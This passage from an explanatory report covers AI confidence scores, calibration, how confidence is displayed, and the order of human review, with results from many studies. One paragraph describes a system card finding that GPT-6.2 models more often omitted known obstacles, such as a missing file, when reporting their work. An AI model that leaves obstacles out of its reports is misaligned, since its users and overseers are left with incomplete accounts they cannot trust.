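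The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, counting a right suggestion as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Here the constant score gets 0.1659 and the original scores get 0.1665, because the overconfidence in the top group slightly outweighs the benefit of telling the groups apart.

Tao and colleagues compared the methods on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model whose token probabilities they could read, using 1,000 factual questions.

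| Method | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Stated number | 0.31 | 0.74 |
| Hedged wording, when told to hedge | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.22 | 0.78 |

Token probabilities had the worst calibration but the best discrimination. Across all tests, sampling did best on average, but the ranking changed with the model and the questions. On a harder set of questions, telling Claude Sonnet 4 to hedge when unsure raised the AUROC of its wording from 0.62 to 0.82, while the same instruction raised GPT-5's only from 0.50 to 0.53.

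### How well calibrated current models are

Most recent measurements use stated confidence, since it is the only score every model can supply. The one closest to office work is Sánchez's *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), in which models answered 41 questions about invented finance and insurance documents, three times each. In one condition the models had only the relevant files, and in the other they had to find them in a full folder. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), models filled gaps in proofs. *ConfidenceBench*, by ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), uses 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, including some that only an eyewitness could answer, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* has 2,500 expert-level questions.

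| Task | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Financial documents (Sánchez) | Stated confidence minus accuracy, for answers stated at 90 or above | Claude Fable 5: 0 points with relevant files only, 5 with the full folder; GPT-5.6-sol: 16 and 17 |
| Faithfulness to a source (Hsiao), without the warning | Calibration error | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.10; GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro: 0.13 |
| Gaps in proofs (*Stress-Testing*) | Calibration error | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1: 0.12; Claude Opus 4.5: 0.13; Gemini 3: 0.27 |
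| Multiple choice (ffrench-Constant and colleagues) | Brier score; random guesses stated at 25% get 0.19 | Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro: 0.10; GPT-5: 0.12; Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: 0.37 |
| Expert questions (Scale Labs) | Calibration error, with large gaps weighted more | GPT-5.4 Pro: 0.38; Claude Opus 4.7: 0.47; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 0.51 |

AI models are no longer all overconfident. When *Humanity's Last Exam* first appeared, every model tested had a calibration error above 0.80 and answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly. The current leader answers 54.8% correctly with a calibration error of 0.39, and the runner-up answers 46.5% correctly with an error of 0.20. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four kinds of question in *ConfidenceBench*, so warning it against overconfidence would presumably make its scores worse.

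Calibration also depends on the task as much as on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro is among the best on *ConfidenceBench*, but it has one of the larger calibration errors among the leaders on *Humanity's Last Exam*. The exam is an extreme case, because its makers kept only questions that earlier models had answered incorrectly. A builder therefore can't assume that a model's published calibration holds for receipts or contracts.

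The two models in Sánchez's test also differ in how useful their scores would be to a reviewer. Given only the relevant files, GPT-5.6-sol stated a confidence of at least 90 for all 123 answers, and 83% of them were right, so its scores give a reviewer little help in choosing which answers to check. Fable 5 was right 95% of the time when it stated 90 or more and 65% of the time when it stated 80 to 89, though only 20 answers fell in the lower range. The automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of their format, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million", so the true gaps are probably smaller than the table shows.

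Training explains part of the remaining overconfidence. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model that guesses scores higher than one that abstains. Hu and colleagues say that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward makes calibration worse. Developers seldom publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

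### Recalibration and why it wears off

A builder can correct scores without touching the model. The builder collects past suggestions with known outcomes, keeps them out of any training, and fits a rule that turns the raw score into the accuracy observed at that score. The simplest rule replaces each group's score with its accuracy, so 95% becomes 85%. Platt scaling fits a smooth curve instead:

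new score = σ(w × logit(old score) + b)

The logit of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), σ converts the result back into a probability, and the data determine w and b. In the accountant's example, w = 0.42 and b = 0.49 turn 95% into 85% and leave 70% unchanged. A score of 99% would become 92%. Temperature scaling, a common alternative, leaves out b. Platt scaling worked most consistently among the methods Yeh and colleagues tried on five open-weight models.

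In the example, the correction lowers the Brier score from 0.1665 to 0.1605, so the scores now do better than the constant 79%. But it doesn't change their order, so they discriminate no better than before. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a small Llama model, after Platt scaling, had a calibration error of only 0.013 on trivia questions but an AUROC of 0.495. That AUROC is no better than chance, so a reviewer couldn't use the scores to decide which answers to check.

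The outcomes must come from real checks, because counting every accepted suggestion as right would make the recalibrated scores too high.

Recalibration also assumes that future cases resemble past ones. Suppose the shop starts importing stock, and the program reads foreign invoices badly. It may still score them 95%, and the fitted rule will still turn that into 85%, even if only 60% are now right. Sánchez's results show a smaller version of the same effect. When Fable 5 had to search the full folder, its average stated confidence in the top band fell only from 94.5 to 93.5, while accuracy in that band fell from 95% to 89%. A rule fitted on the easier condition would not have corrected for this drop in accuracy. A new model or a reworded prompt can also change the scores, so a builder has to keep checking a sample of recent cases and refit the rule after each change.

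### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction lets a program list several categories, rather than score one suggestion, with a guarantee of how often the list will include the right one. It works with any score, including a confidence number in the model's output or the frequency of an answer across repeated samples, so builders can use it with closed models.

Suppose the accountant has found the right category for 99 receipts. For each one, the builder notes the score the program gave that category, whether or not it was the program's first choice, and ranks the scores from highest to lowest. The 90th score is 12%, so from then on the program lists every category that scores at least 12%. The list may contain only "repairs" for a clear receipt, and "repairs", "private" and "office supplies" for an unclear one.

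If the new receipt comes from the same mix as the other 99, the list will contain the right category at least 90% of the time. This is because the right category's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and in 90 of those places it is at least as high as the cut-off. Poor scores don't weaken this guarantee. They only make the lists longer, and from a list of eight categories the owner can at least see that the program can't identify the right one.

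The 90% is an average over many receipts. For example, the list could include the right category for 96% of 900 routine receipts but only 36% of 100 unusual ones. A list containing only "repairs" therefore doesn't mean that "repairs" has a 90% chance of being right for this receipt. The guarantee also averages over which receipts the accountant happened to check. With only 99 checked receipts, the long-run rate for a particular cut-off could easily be 86% or 94%.

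The guarantee would fail for imported invoices, just as recalibration does, because they don't come from the same mix. The method also needs a complete list of possible answers, which exists for cost categories but not for a program that drafts contract clauses.

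## Showing confidence to the person who decides

A confidence score can improve a decision only if it changes what the person does. A score of 92% beside "repairs" might lead the shop owner to accept the category at once, look at the receipt again or try to remember what the paint was for. Designers can show the same estimate in several ways, and she has to do something different with each.

| Display | In the bookkeeping program | What the designer wants her to do |
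|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "Repairs, 92%" | Weigh the number against her own view and choose her own cut-off |
| Bands | "High" or "low" | Accept the high ones quickly and check the low ones |
| Hedged wording | "I'm not sure, but this looks like repairs" | Slow down without having to interpret a number |
| Highlighted words | The word "paint" marked in red | Check that detail and skip the rest |
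| Score per step | "Hardware store, 98%; bought for the shop, 60%" | Find the weakest step and check it |
| Score only when low | A warning on a few receipts, nothing on the others | Save her attention for the warnings |

If confidence is shown in bands, the designer chooses where "high" starts, which should depend on the cost of errors and checks. Suppose checking a receipt takes €0.20 worth of the owner's time and a wrong category costs her €4. If a check always catches the error, it pays for itself when the chance of an error is above 0.20 / 4, or 5%, so "high" should start at 95%. If she catches only half the errors, that threshold doubles to 10%, and "high" can start at 90%. A percentage lets her choose her own cut-off, for instance in a year when she expects a tax audit, but then she has to compare each receipt's percentage with it.

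### What people take a score to mean

People disagree about what a confidence score measures. For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight users of AI chatbots and showed them mock-ups with labels and percentages. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as a measure of how closely the answer followed its source. One assumed that a very confident system had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

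Someone who takes a confidence score of 85% to mean "already checked" will accept the suggestion, while someone who takes it as odds will expect about one in seven such suggestions to be wrong. A designer could prevent some of this confusion by putting the track record next to the score: "Of the last 60 suggestions with this score, 51 were right."

People also say they want confidence information, but they often check answers in other ways. In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users. Of these, 79% considered it important to know when an AI was unsure about health advice, and 77% said the same about legal matters. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of their least common ways of checking an answer, and they were more likely to search the web or look at the sources.

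### Percentages, labels and hedges

In an influential experiment published in 2020, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tested how confidence scores and explanations affect people's use of AI advice. According to the summary in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), people who saw a confidence score for each case accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but their decisions didn't improve.

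Newer work confirms that people respond to the score, though the response can be small. In June 2025 Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults one screenshot each of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about a houseplant, a physics exercise or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. A control group saw only the answer. Five other groups each saw it with one of these additions: a plain "high" or "low" label below the answer, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with confident or hedged wording.

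Participants rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 on a five-point scale when they saw a high-confidence indicator and 3.62 when they saw a low-confidence one. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the indicator and the answer's actual correctness had about the same small effect on ratings. Correctness had little effect even though the wrong drug answer gave a starting dose five times too high.

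Plain labels led to slightly more trust than percentages, although most of the interviewees had preferred percentages because they seemed more exact. Neither finding shows which format a co-pilot should use, because participants rated an answer without having to act on it. Also, a display that lowers trust is helpful when the answer is wrong.

The differences between formats disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. Among those who had seen a confidence indicator, trust fell by 1.42 points after a wrong answer and rose by 0.45 after a right one. Confident errors reduced trust the most, so Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious indicators may be preferable. That might protect a product's reputation, but deliberately low scores would also encourage people to override correct suggestions, which the doctors in the knee study already did too often.

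A co-pilot can express uncertainty in words instead of numbers, but the effect depends on the phrasing. Kim and colleagues tested this in a 2024 experiment, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) report in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* that "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on the model when it was wrong, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. A company that rewords its warnings to sound more professional may therefore weaken them.

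### Warnings on doubtful cases only

A program that warns only when confidence is low has to pick the right cases. Poelitz and colleagues tested how much this matters with recordings of a puzzle task. A person described a piece, and an AI that could see the pieces chose one, placed it and sent a message. The 210 participants read the exchange from the person's side, mostly without seeing the board, and judged whether the AI had placed the right piece.

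With the AI's original message, participants accepted 78% of wrong placements and were no better than chance at telling right placements from wrong ones. The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece to every message, and a hedge to messages about placements they knew to be wrong. Participants then accepted only 36% of wrong placements but still accepted 74% of right ones. The description accounts for part of this improvement.

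In a real product, no one knows in advance which suggestions are wrong, so the researchers also placed hedges using the model's own estimate of its uncertainty. That estimate separated right from wrong placements with an AUROC of only about 0.55. These hedges didn't improve participants' decisions, and Poelitz and colleagues conclude that they can do more harm than good. People deferred to the hedge whether or not it was in the right place, which helps explain why a warning that works well in a laboratory can fail in a product.

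Even fairly good warnings can lead people to miss errors in the suggestions that don't have one. Suppose 100 of the bookkeeping program's 1,000 suggestions are wrong, and it puts a warning on 60 of the wrong ones and 90 of the right ones. Of the 150 suggestions with a warning, 40% are wrong, so checking them is worthwhile. But the other 850 still contain 40 errors, or nearly 5%. If the owner assumes that every suggestion without a warning is right, she will miss all 40, including some she might have caught if the program had shown no warnings.

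Models also don't reliably signal uncertainty. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 asked for clarification on only 3.5% to 16.7% of instructions in the puzzle task, and often acted without asking when their uncertainty was highest. A builder who wants a warning on uncertain cases therefore has to compute the uncertainty separately and display it.

### Highlighted words and scored steps

Long answers contain many claims, and a single confidence score doesn't show which ones to check. Villavicencio and colleagues compared confidence displays with three levels of detail. Their 192 participants, nearly all graduates and none with medical jobs, answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Each question came with a prepared answer from GPT-4o-mini, and four of the eight prepared answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before answering.

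One group saw no confidence information. A second saw a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The last group saw uncertain words shaded red, darker for greater uncertainty, and could adjust how many words the program highlighted.

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Agreed when it was wrong | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Accuracy |
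|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 52% | 4.25 | 66% |
| Whole answer | 66% | 55% | 4.09 | 62% |
| Each step | 67% | 52% | 3.96 | 65% |
| Highlighted words | 73% | 57% | 4.16 | 65% |

None of the displays raised accuracy, and the differences in that column are small enough to be due to chance. Highlighting words made people agree with the AI more often, whether its answer was right or wrong. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the highlighting reassures people about the unmarked text, so if a paragraph has four red words, the rest may look safe. Participants were divided, and some called the shading "visual noise".

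Scores for each step made people less likely to check the answer elsewhere. They clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without scores, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. They may have taken the diagram as a sign that someone had already checked the answer. But people who saw the diagram searched on 34% of questions when the AI was wrong and 16% when it was right, so they seem to have skipped mainly the searches they didn't need. Their accuracy still didn't improve, probably because a search often didn't help a layperson settle a hard medical question. One participant reported verifying the answers carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of them right.

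The single score for the whole answer did little except lower people's confidence in their own answers. A designer might want that effect on an overconfident reviewer, but it didn't improve decisions in this experiment.

The experiment can't separate the effect of each format from the effect of how the system computed the scores. The highlighting used token probabilities, so a word may turn red only because the model could have used a synonym. The other two displays used confidence scores that the model generated as text. The researchers also left the models' usual overconfidence largely in place, to test the scores that current products might show. Better scores might have produced a different result.

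Highlighting seems more promising when it marks places where the person is likely to have work to do. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which the program highlighted code that programmers were likely to edit. The programmers finished faster and preferred the highlights. Warren and colleagues also cite a study in which highlighting uncertain parts of an answer reduced over-reliance but made people reject more correct answers.

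### Why a well-calibrated score may not help

Better calibration would not solve all of these problems. According to Poelitz and colleagues, decisions in the 2020 experiment by Zhang and colleagues did not improve because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. People could tell from a low score when to rely on themselves, but their own judgment in those cases was no better than the AI's.

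In the earlier example, 12 of the 40 suggestions scored 70% were wrong, so the accountant is right to check those receipts. But if the errors all concern paint that could have been for the shop or the owner's kitchen, she can't identify them from the receipts alone. She would have to ask the owner, much as the fact-checkers described earlier turned to the web.

People also combine the score badly with their own judgement. In the medical experiment, participants who saw no confidence display got a third of the questions wrong, yet they rated their confidence in their own answers at 4.25 out of 5 and in the AI's at 3.58. People that sure of their own answers, as the overconfident fact-checkers also were, have little reason to reconsider them because of a confidence score.

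Experts may have good reason to ignore confidence scores. The quiz tournament in *AI, Take the Wheel*, published in May 2026, involved 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. Each team gave its own answer, then saw two agents' answers with confidence scores and explanations before settling on a final answer. An observer studied recordings of the discussions to see what persuaded the teams. Teams followed confidence scores in only 2.2% of decisions, and doing so led to the right answer 52.3% of the time.

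When asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one agent wrongly answered carbon with 93% confidence, while another correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. Different people had built the agents, and nothing ensured that 93% from one meant the same as 93% from another. The researchers recommend putting the scores of different models on a common scale. The same problem can arise in a co-pilot with only one model if the provider replaces that model, because the owner may go on treating 93% as she did before.

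The players relied more on what they had seen the agents do. On some questions, an agent could answer for the team without approval, but teams could mute agents they didn't trust. An agent's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether a team muted it, and eight of nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving their agents active. When two agents disagreed, teams picked the right one 27% of the time early in the tournament and 75% later. But the players learned the correct answer after each question, whereas a shop owner may not learn about a wrong category until an audit, if ever.

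Poelitz and colleagues cite earlier work by Rechkemmer and Yin, which similarly found that the accuracy people observe affects their acceptance more than stated confidence does. The tournament's researchers recommend showing users the AI's past successes and failures by subject. For the shop owner, "right on 9 of 10 fuel receipts and 5 of 10 paint receipts" may be more useful than two percentages, if someone has checked those receipts.

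### Matching the score to the person's own confidence

Even a calibrated score can mislead someone who uses it sensibly, as Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez showed in 2023 for yes-or-no decisions. In the following example, the program estimates the chance that a receipt belongs to the shop, and the owner forms her own view before she sees the estimate.

| | Program's estimate: 40% | Program's estimate: 60% |
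|---|---|---|
| She thinks it is private | 80 receipts, 30% belong to the shop | 20 receipts, 20% belong to the shop |
| She thinks it is the shop's | 20 receipts, 80% belong to the shop | 80 receipts, 70% belong to the shop |
| All | 100 receipts, 40% belong to the shop | 100 receipts, 60% belong to the shop |

The bottom row shows perfect calibration, but in each row above it, the higher estimate goes with a lower chance that the receipt belongs to the shop. This could happen because she and the program both usually go by the store's name. When she disagrees, it is often because she remembers the purchase, so her view is more reliable.

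If entering a private cost as the shop's does three times as much harm as the opposite mistake, she should enter a receipt as the shop's only when the chance that it is the shop's is above 75%. So when she thinks a receipt is the shop's, she should enter it if the program's estimate is 40% and leave it out if the estimate is 60%. Nobody would use a score that way, and she can't reach the best result if a higher estimate makes her more willing to enter a receipt, as it should with a sensible score.

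Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez therefore propose a further requirement, human alignment. Let h be the person's own confidence that the answer is yes, before she sees the AI's, and b the AI's confidence. The two are perfectly aligned if:

P(yes | h, b) ≤ P(yes | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′

If both the person and the AI are at least as confident about one group of cases as about another, "yes" must be at least as likely in the first group as in the second. The table fails this test because the chance of "yes" falls from left to right in each of the owner's two rows. In a card-game experiment with 703 people that the same researchers published in 2025, closer alignment was associated with better decisions.

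Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, ask how alignment affects the speed at which someone can learn to use the score. They measure this by regret, the total value lost over T decisions compared with using the best rule from the start. Suppose the person has H levels of confidence and the AI has B. They prove that, without further assumptions, every method of learning will in some situations have an expected regret that grows at least in proportion to:

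√(H × B × T)

With four levels of human confidence and ten AI scores, there are 40 combinations, and the person may have to learn from experience what to do in each. Perfect alignment makes the problem simpler. For each level of her own confidence there is a single cut-off, and the best decision is "yes" whenever the AI's score is above it. She then has four cut-offs to learn, and every case at a given level helps her find the one for that level. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that a simple algorithm can learn them with expected regret that grows no faster than in proportion to:

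√(H × T × log T)

The bound no longer depends on the number of AI scores, so finer scores don't make learning harder. It also doesn't depend on H if H is small enough compared with the number of decisions.

They then ran the algorithm on recorded decisions from the card game and from another study, in which 471 people judged paintings, sarcasm, photographs of cities and census records. Alignment was imperfect in this data, but the algorithm still lost less than one that learned every combination separately, except on the census task, where the chance of a "yes" didn't rise steadily with the AI's score.

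These results are about algorithms, so they don't prove that people would learn faster. The proofs also assume that decisions are yes-or-no and that the person always finds out the right answer, whatever she decided. A doctor who starts an antibiotic before the lab results arrive finds out when they do, but a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the customer would have repaid it.

A builder can improve alignment by adjusting the AI's scores separately for each level of the person's confidence. In the example, when the owner thinks a receipt is the shop's, the program would show 80% instead of 40% and 70% instead of 60%. She could then follow the score sensibly and reach the best result. But she would have to enter her view before seeing the score, which takes time on every receipt. The program would also need enough checked cases at each level of her confidence, and the adjusted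 scores may not fit another user.

### What the score leaves out

A confidence score covers only what is in the output, so it doesn't show whether anything is missing. Suppose the bookkeeping program reports that it has filed all of March's receipts with an average confidence of 96%, but it left out three photographs it couldn't open. Even if every category in the report is right and the 96% is perfectly calibrated, the owner's records are missing three expenses.

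This happens with current models. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. On most other alignment tests they performed about as well as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The system card, OpenAI's safety report on the models, covers this behaviour under the heading "Blocker Deception". According to its summary, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Better estimates of uncertainty wouldn't help if the model has already met the obstacle and doesn't report it.

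OpenAI found that added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. A builder can likewise tell a model to list every file it couldn't read and every step it skipped. But the model also generates that list, so it can be incomplete. Ordinary software can check separately by counting the photographs that went in and the entries that came out. If the owner took 212 photographs and the program filed 209 receipts, it should show her the three missing ones before she approves the month's receipts.

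## The order of review, explanations and required checks

So far, the bookkeeping program has suggested "repairs" as soon as the shop owner photographs a receipt. It could show the suggestion later, and the timing affects how much work she does and which errors she catches.

| Order | What happens | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion first | She sees "repairs" and keeps or changes it | Fast | A wrong suggestion becomes her starting point |
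| Own answer first | She picks a category, then sees the program's and can change hers | She thinks about every receipt, and disagreements tell her which to recheck | She does all the work and may defend an answer she has already given |
| On request | She taps a button if she wants a suggestion | No interruption on easy receipts | She won't ask about errors she doesn't suspect |
| Second reader | She files the whole month, then the program lists what it would change | It can catch omissions, such as a receipt she forgot to file | It saves no filing time, and she may take less care if she expects a check |

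A program used as a second reader takes little of the reviewer's attention if it lists only the receipts they categorized differently. If she and the program each get 90 of 100 receipts right and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on 18 or 19, and she has to recheck only those. The list won't include receipts that both put in the same wrong category.

### How much the order matters

People who see an answer before forming their own tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment on this effect by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed a new AI product had suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms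 correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly. Nobody rated the mammograms without a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how many of these errors the radiologists would have made anyway.

In *First Impressions* (September 2026), Wang, Goyal and colleagues varied whether people read an AI summary of customer reviews before or after reading four of those reviews. The 278 participants rated each of four Amazon products on a five-point scale after reading its description, then again after the summary and after the reviews. The researchers had reworded the summaries to make them clearly positive or negative. A summary shifted attitudes in the direction of its slant by about 0.9 points when it came before the reviews and 0.4 when it came after. The reviews had about the same influence in either position.

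People often failed to notice this influence. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the summary had influenced them more, so asking users whether an AI swayed them isn't a reliable test. These were shoppers' opinions with no right answer, so the study shows anchoring but not that it led to errors. It still suggests that someone who has to judge a long document should read it before the AI's summary, though this loses much of the time the summary was meant to save.

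Anchoring can also improve decisions if the AI is good. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 American physicians work through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis first, and the other answered first and could then revise their answers.

| | Average score | Time per case |
|---|---|---|
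| Physicians' own answers, without AI | 75% | – |
| Own answer first, then AI | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI first | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | – |

The three-point gap between the two orders could be due to chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. But the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone did about as well as the physicians who used it, so staying close to its answer usually helped their scores. Staying close to a weaker AI's answer could lower them.

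The trial also found that the model anchored on physicians' answers. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the chat with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time in this group, compared with 3% in the AI-first group, even though the prompt instructed the model to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answers. The model was therefore a poor source of independent second opinions. A builder can prevent this by having the software send the model only the case and compare the two answers afterwards.

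Letting people choose when to ask for help doesn't make them more critical of the help they get. *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval* (Ortmann Lee, 2026) describes a Wharton study in which people answered reasoning questions and could consult an AI. Their accuracy rose by about 25 points when the AI was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong. When people consulted the AI on a question it got wrong, they accepted its answer about 80% of the time.

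### Cognitive forcing

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick, automatic response and makes the person think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three of these in *To trust or to think* (2021), an online experiment in which 199 people made nutrition decisions with the help of AI suggestions. Some participants had to answer before they saw the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to click to see it. As a group, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation straight away.

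Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. A company that judges its product by customer satisfaction will therefore be tempted to remove the forcing step, even though it prevents errors. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't.

Less over-reliance also doesn't guarantee better decisions, because people who answer first may stick to their own wrong answers, as the doctors in the knee study did. Answering first makes most sense where the person is at least as good as the AI, or where accepting a wrong suggestion does far more harm than rejecting a right one. It also records the person's initial judgement, so an organisation could require it on a small sample of cases to measure reliance without slowing down the rest.

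### Planted errors in trials with professionals

Researchers can test automation bias directly by giving professionals advice with deliberate errors in it. NEJM Clinician reports a trial in which 44 physicians diagnosed six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Its suggestions were error-free for one group and had serious errors inserted for the other. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted it, and those exposed to the errors had significantly lower diagnostic scores, even though all the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI.

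Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training worked on six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice contained planted errors in three of them. Half saw only the advice. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light, based on the average verdict of three other language models. Physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true effect could plausibly range from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

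The trial tested both warnings together, so it can't show whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light helped. Planted errors may also be easier for other models to detect than errors a model makes by itself. If all four models make the same mistake, the light will still be green.

In a trial with lung pathologists, the AI's predictions did little total harm, mainly because the AI was rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists became less accurate after seeing the AI's prediction in only 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%). In 12 of those, they clearly adopted an error by the AI. The AI was wrong in 120 observations, so they adopted about one in ten of its errors. The radiologists reading mammograms saw wrong suggestions in 30% of the later cases, so their results are a poor guide to the harm a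 more accurate product would do.

Better decisions may also fail to help the people they affect. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) reports that, in a large trial, an AI tool improved the quality of clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change short-term patient outcomes.

### When explanations help

An explanation helps a person find an error if checking it takes less work than doing the task again. Suppose the bookkeeping program categorizes a paint receipt as "repairs" and adds "because you repainted the shop in March". The owner knows at once whether that is true. If it instead adds "because businesses often buy paint to maintain their premises", she learns nothing about this receipt, but the suggestion sounds better supported.

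Language models can easily produce the second kind of explanation. Sun (2026) points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its answer. The owner can still use such an explanation if it contains facts she can check, but she can't treat it as evidence that the program reasoned well.

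Cohen, Feng and colleagues found in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (April 2026) that the value of explanations depends on the task. In the first of three experiments, 27 people tried to work out the missing panel in visual patterns. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could revise their answer each time. Accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after the AI's answer and was 49% after the explanation. Confidence hardly changed after the AI's answer but rose after the explanation, even though accuracy did not.

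A second experiment with 100 people and harder puzzles also found no significant benefit from explanations. In the third experiment, 80 people answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers chose questions so that the AI answered six out of ten correctly.

| What people saw | Kept right suggestions | Corrected wrong ones | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
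| With a probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

On the logic questions, people who saw the AI's explanation kept more right suggestions and corrected more wrong ones, and they were the only group to beat the AI's 60% accuracy. This is probably because a logic question contains everything needed to check an argument about it, so a reader can compare each step with the text. To check a written description of a visual pattern, people have to work out much of the pattern again. Even on the logic questions, though, people left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected. With 20 people in each group, the exact figures are uncertain.

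Radiologists also did better with step-by-step reasoning in Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues' *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). In it, 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each, either alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher with step-by-step reasoning than without advice. It was 5.0 points higher with a short answer and 2.5 points higher with a list of five possible diagnoses, but both of these gains could be due to chance.

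The step-by-step reasoning may account for only part of the benefit, because the three prompts also produced different diagnoses. GPT-4 was right in 80% of the cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave a short answer, and 65% when it listed five diagnoses, counting only its first choice. For a woman with a tumour in a blind eye, the step-by-step answer correctly identified a melanoma that had started in the eye, while the list of five didn't include it. To separate the effect of the explanation from that of the more accurate diagnoses, researchers would have to show radiologists the same diagnosis with different explanations.

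*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

Citations can both help and mislead. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with links to medical sources. They judged whether each source supported the AI's answer before giving their final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the effect of the AI's advice varied greatly with how they judged the sources.

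| Physician's view of the sources | Physician wrong, AI right: switched to the AI's answer | Physician right, AI wrong: kept own answer |
|---|---|---|
| None supported the AI's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| At least one supported it | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

The physicians had good reason to pay attention to the sources. When most of the physicians who rated a question found a source that supported the AI's answer, the AI was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% on the other questions. But when the AI was wrong and a source seemed to support it, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. These numbers are small, and the link may run partly the other way, since a physician who already found the answer convincing may have read the source more generously. A citation makes it easy to check that a source contains a claim, but the physician still has to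 judge whether the claim applies to the patient.

### Requiring evidence before a decision

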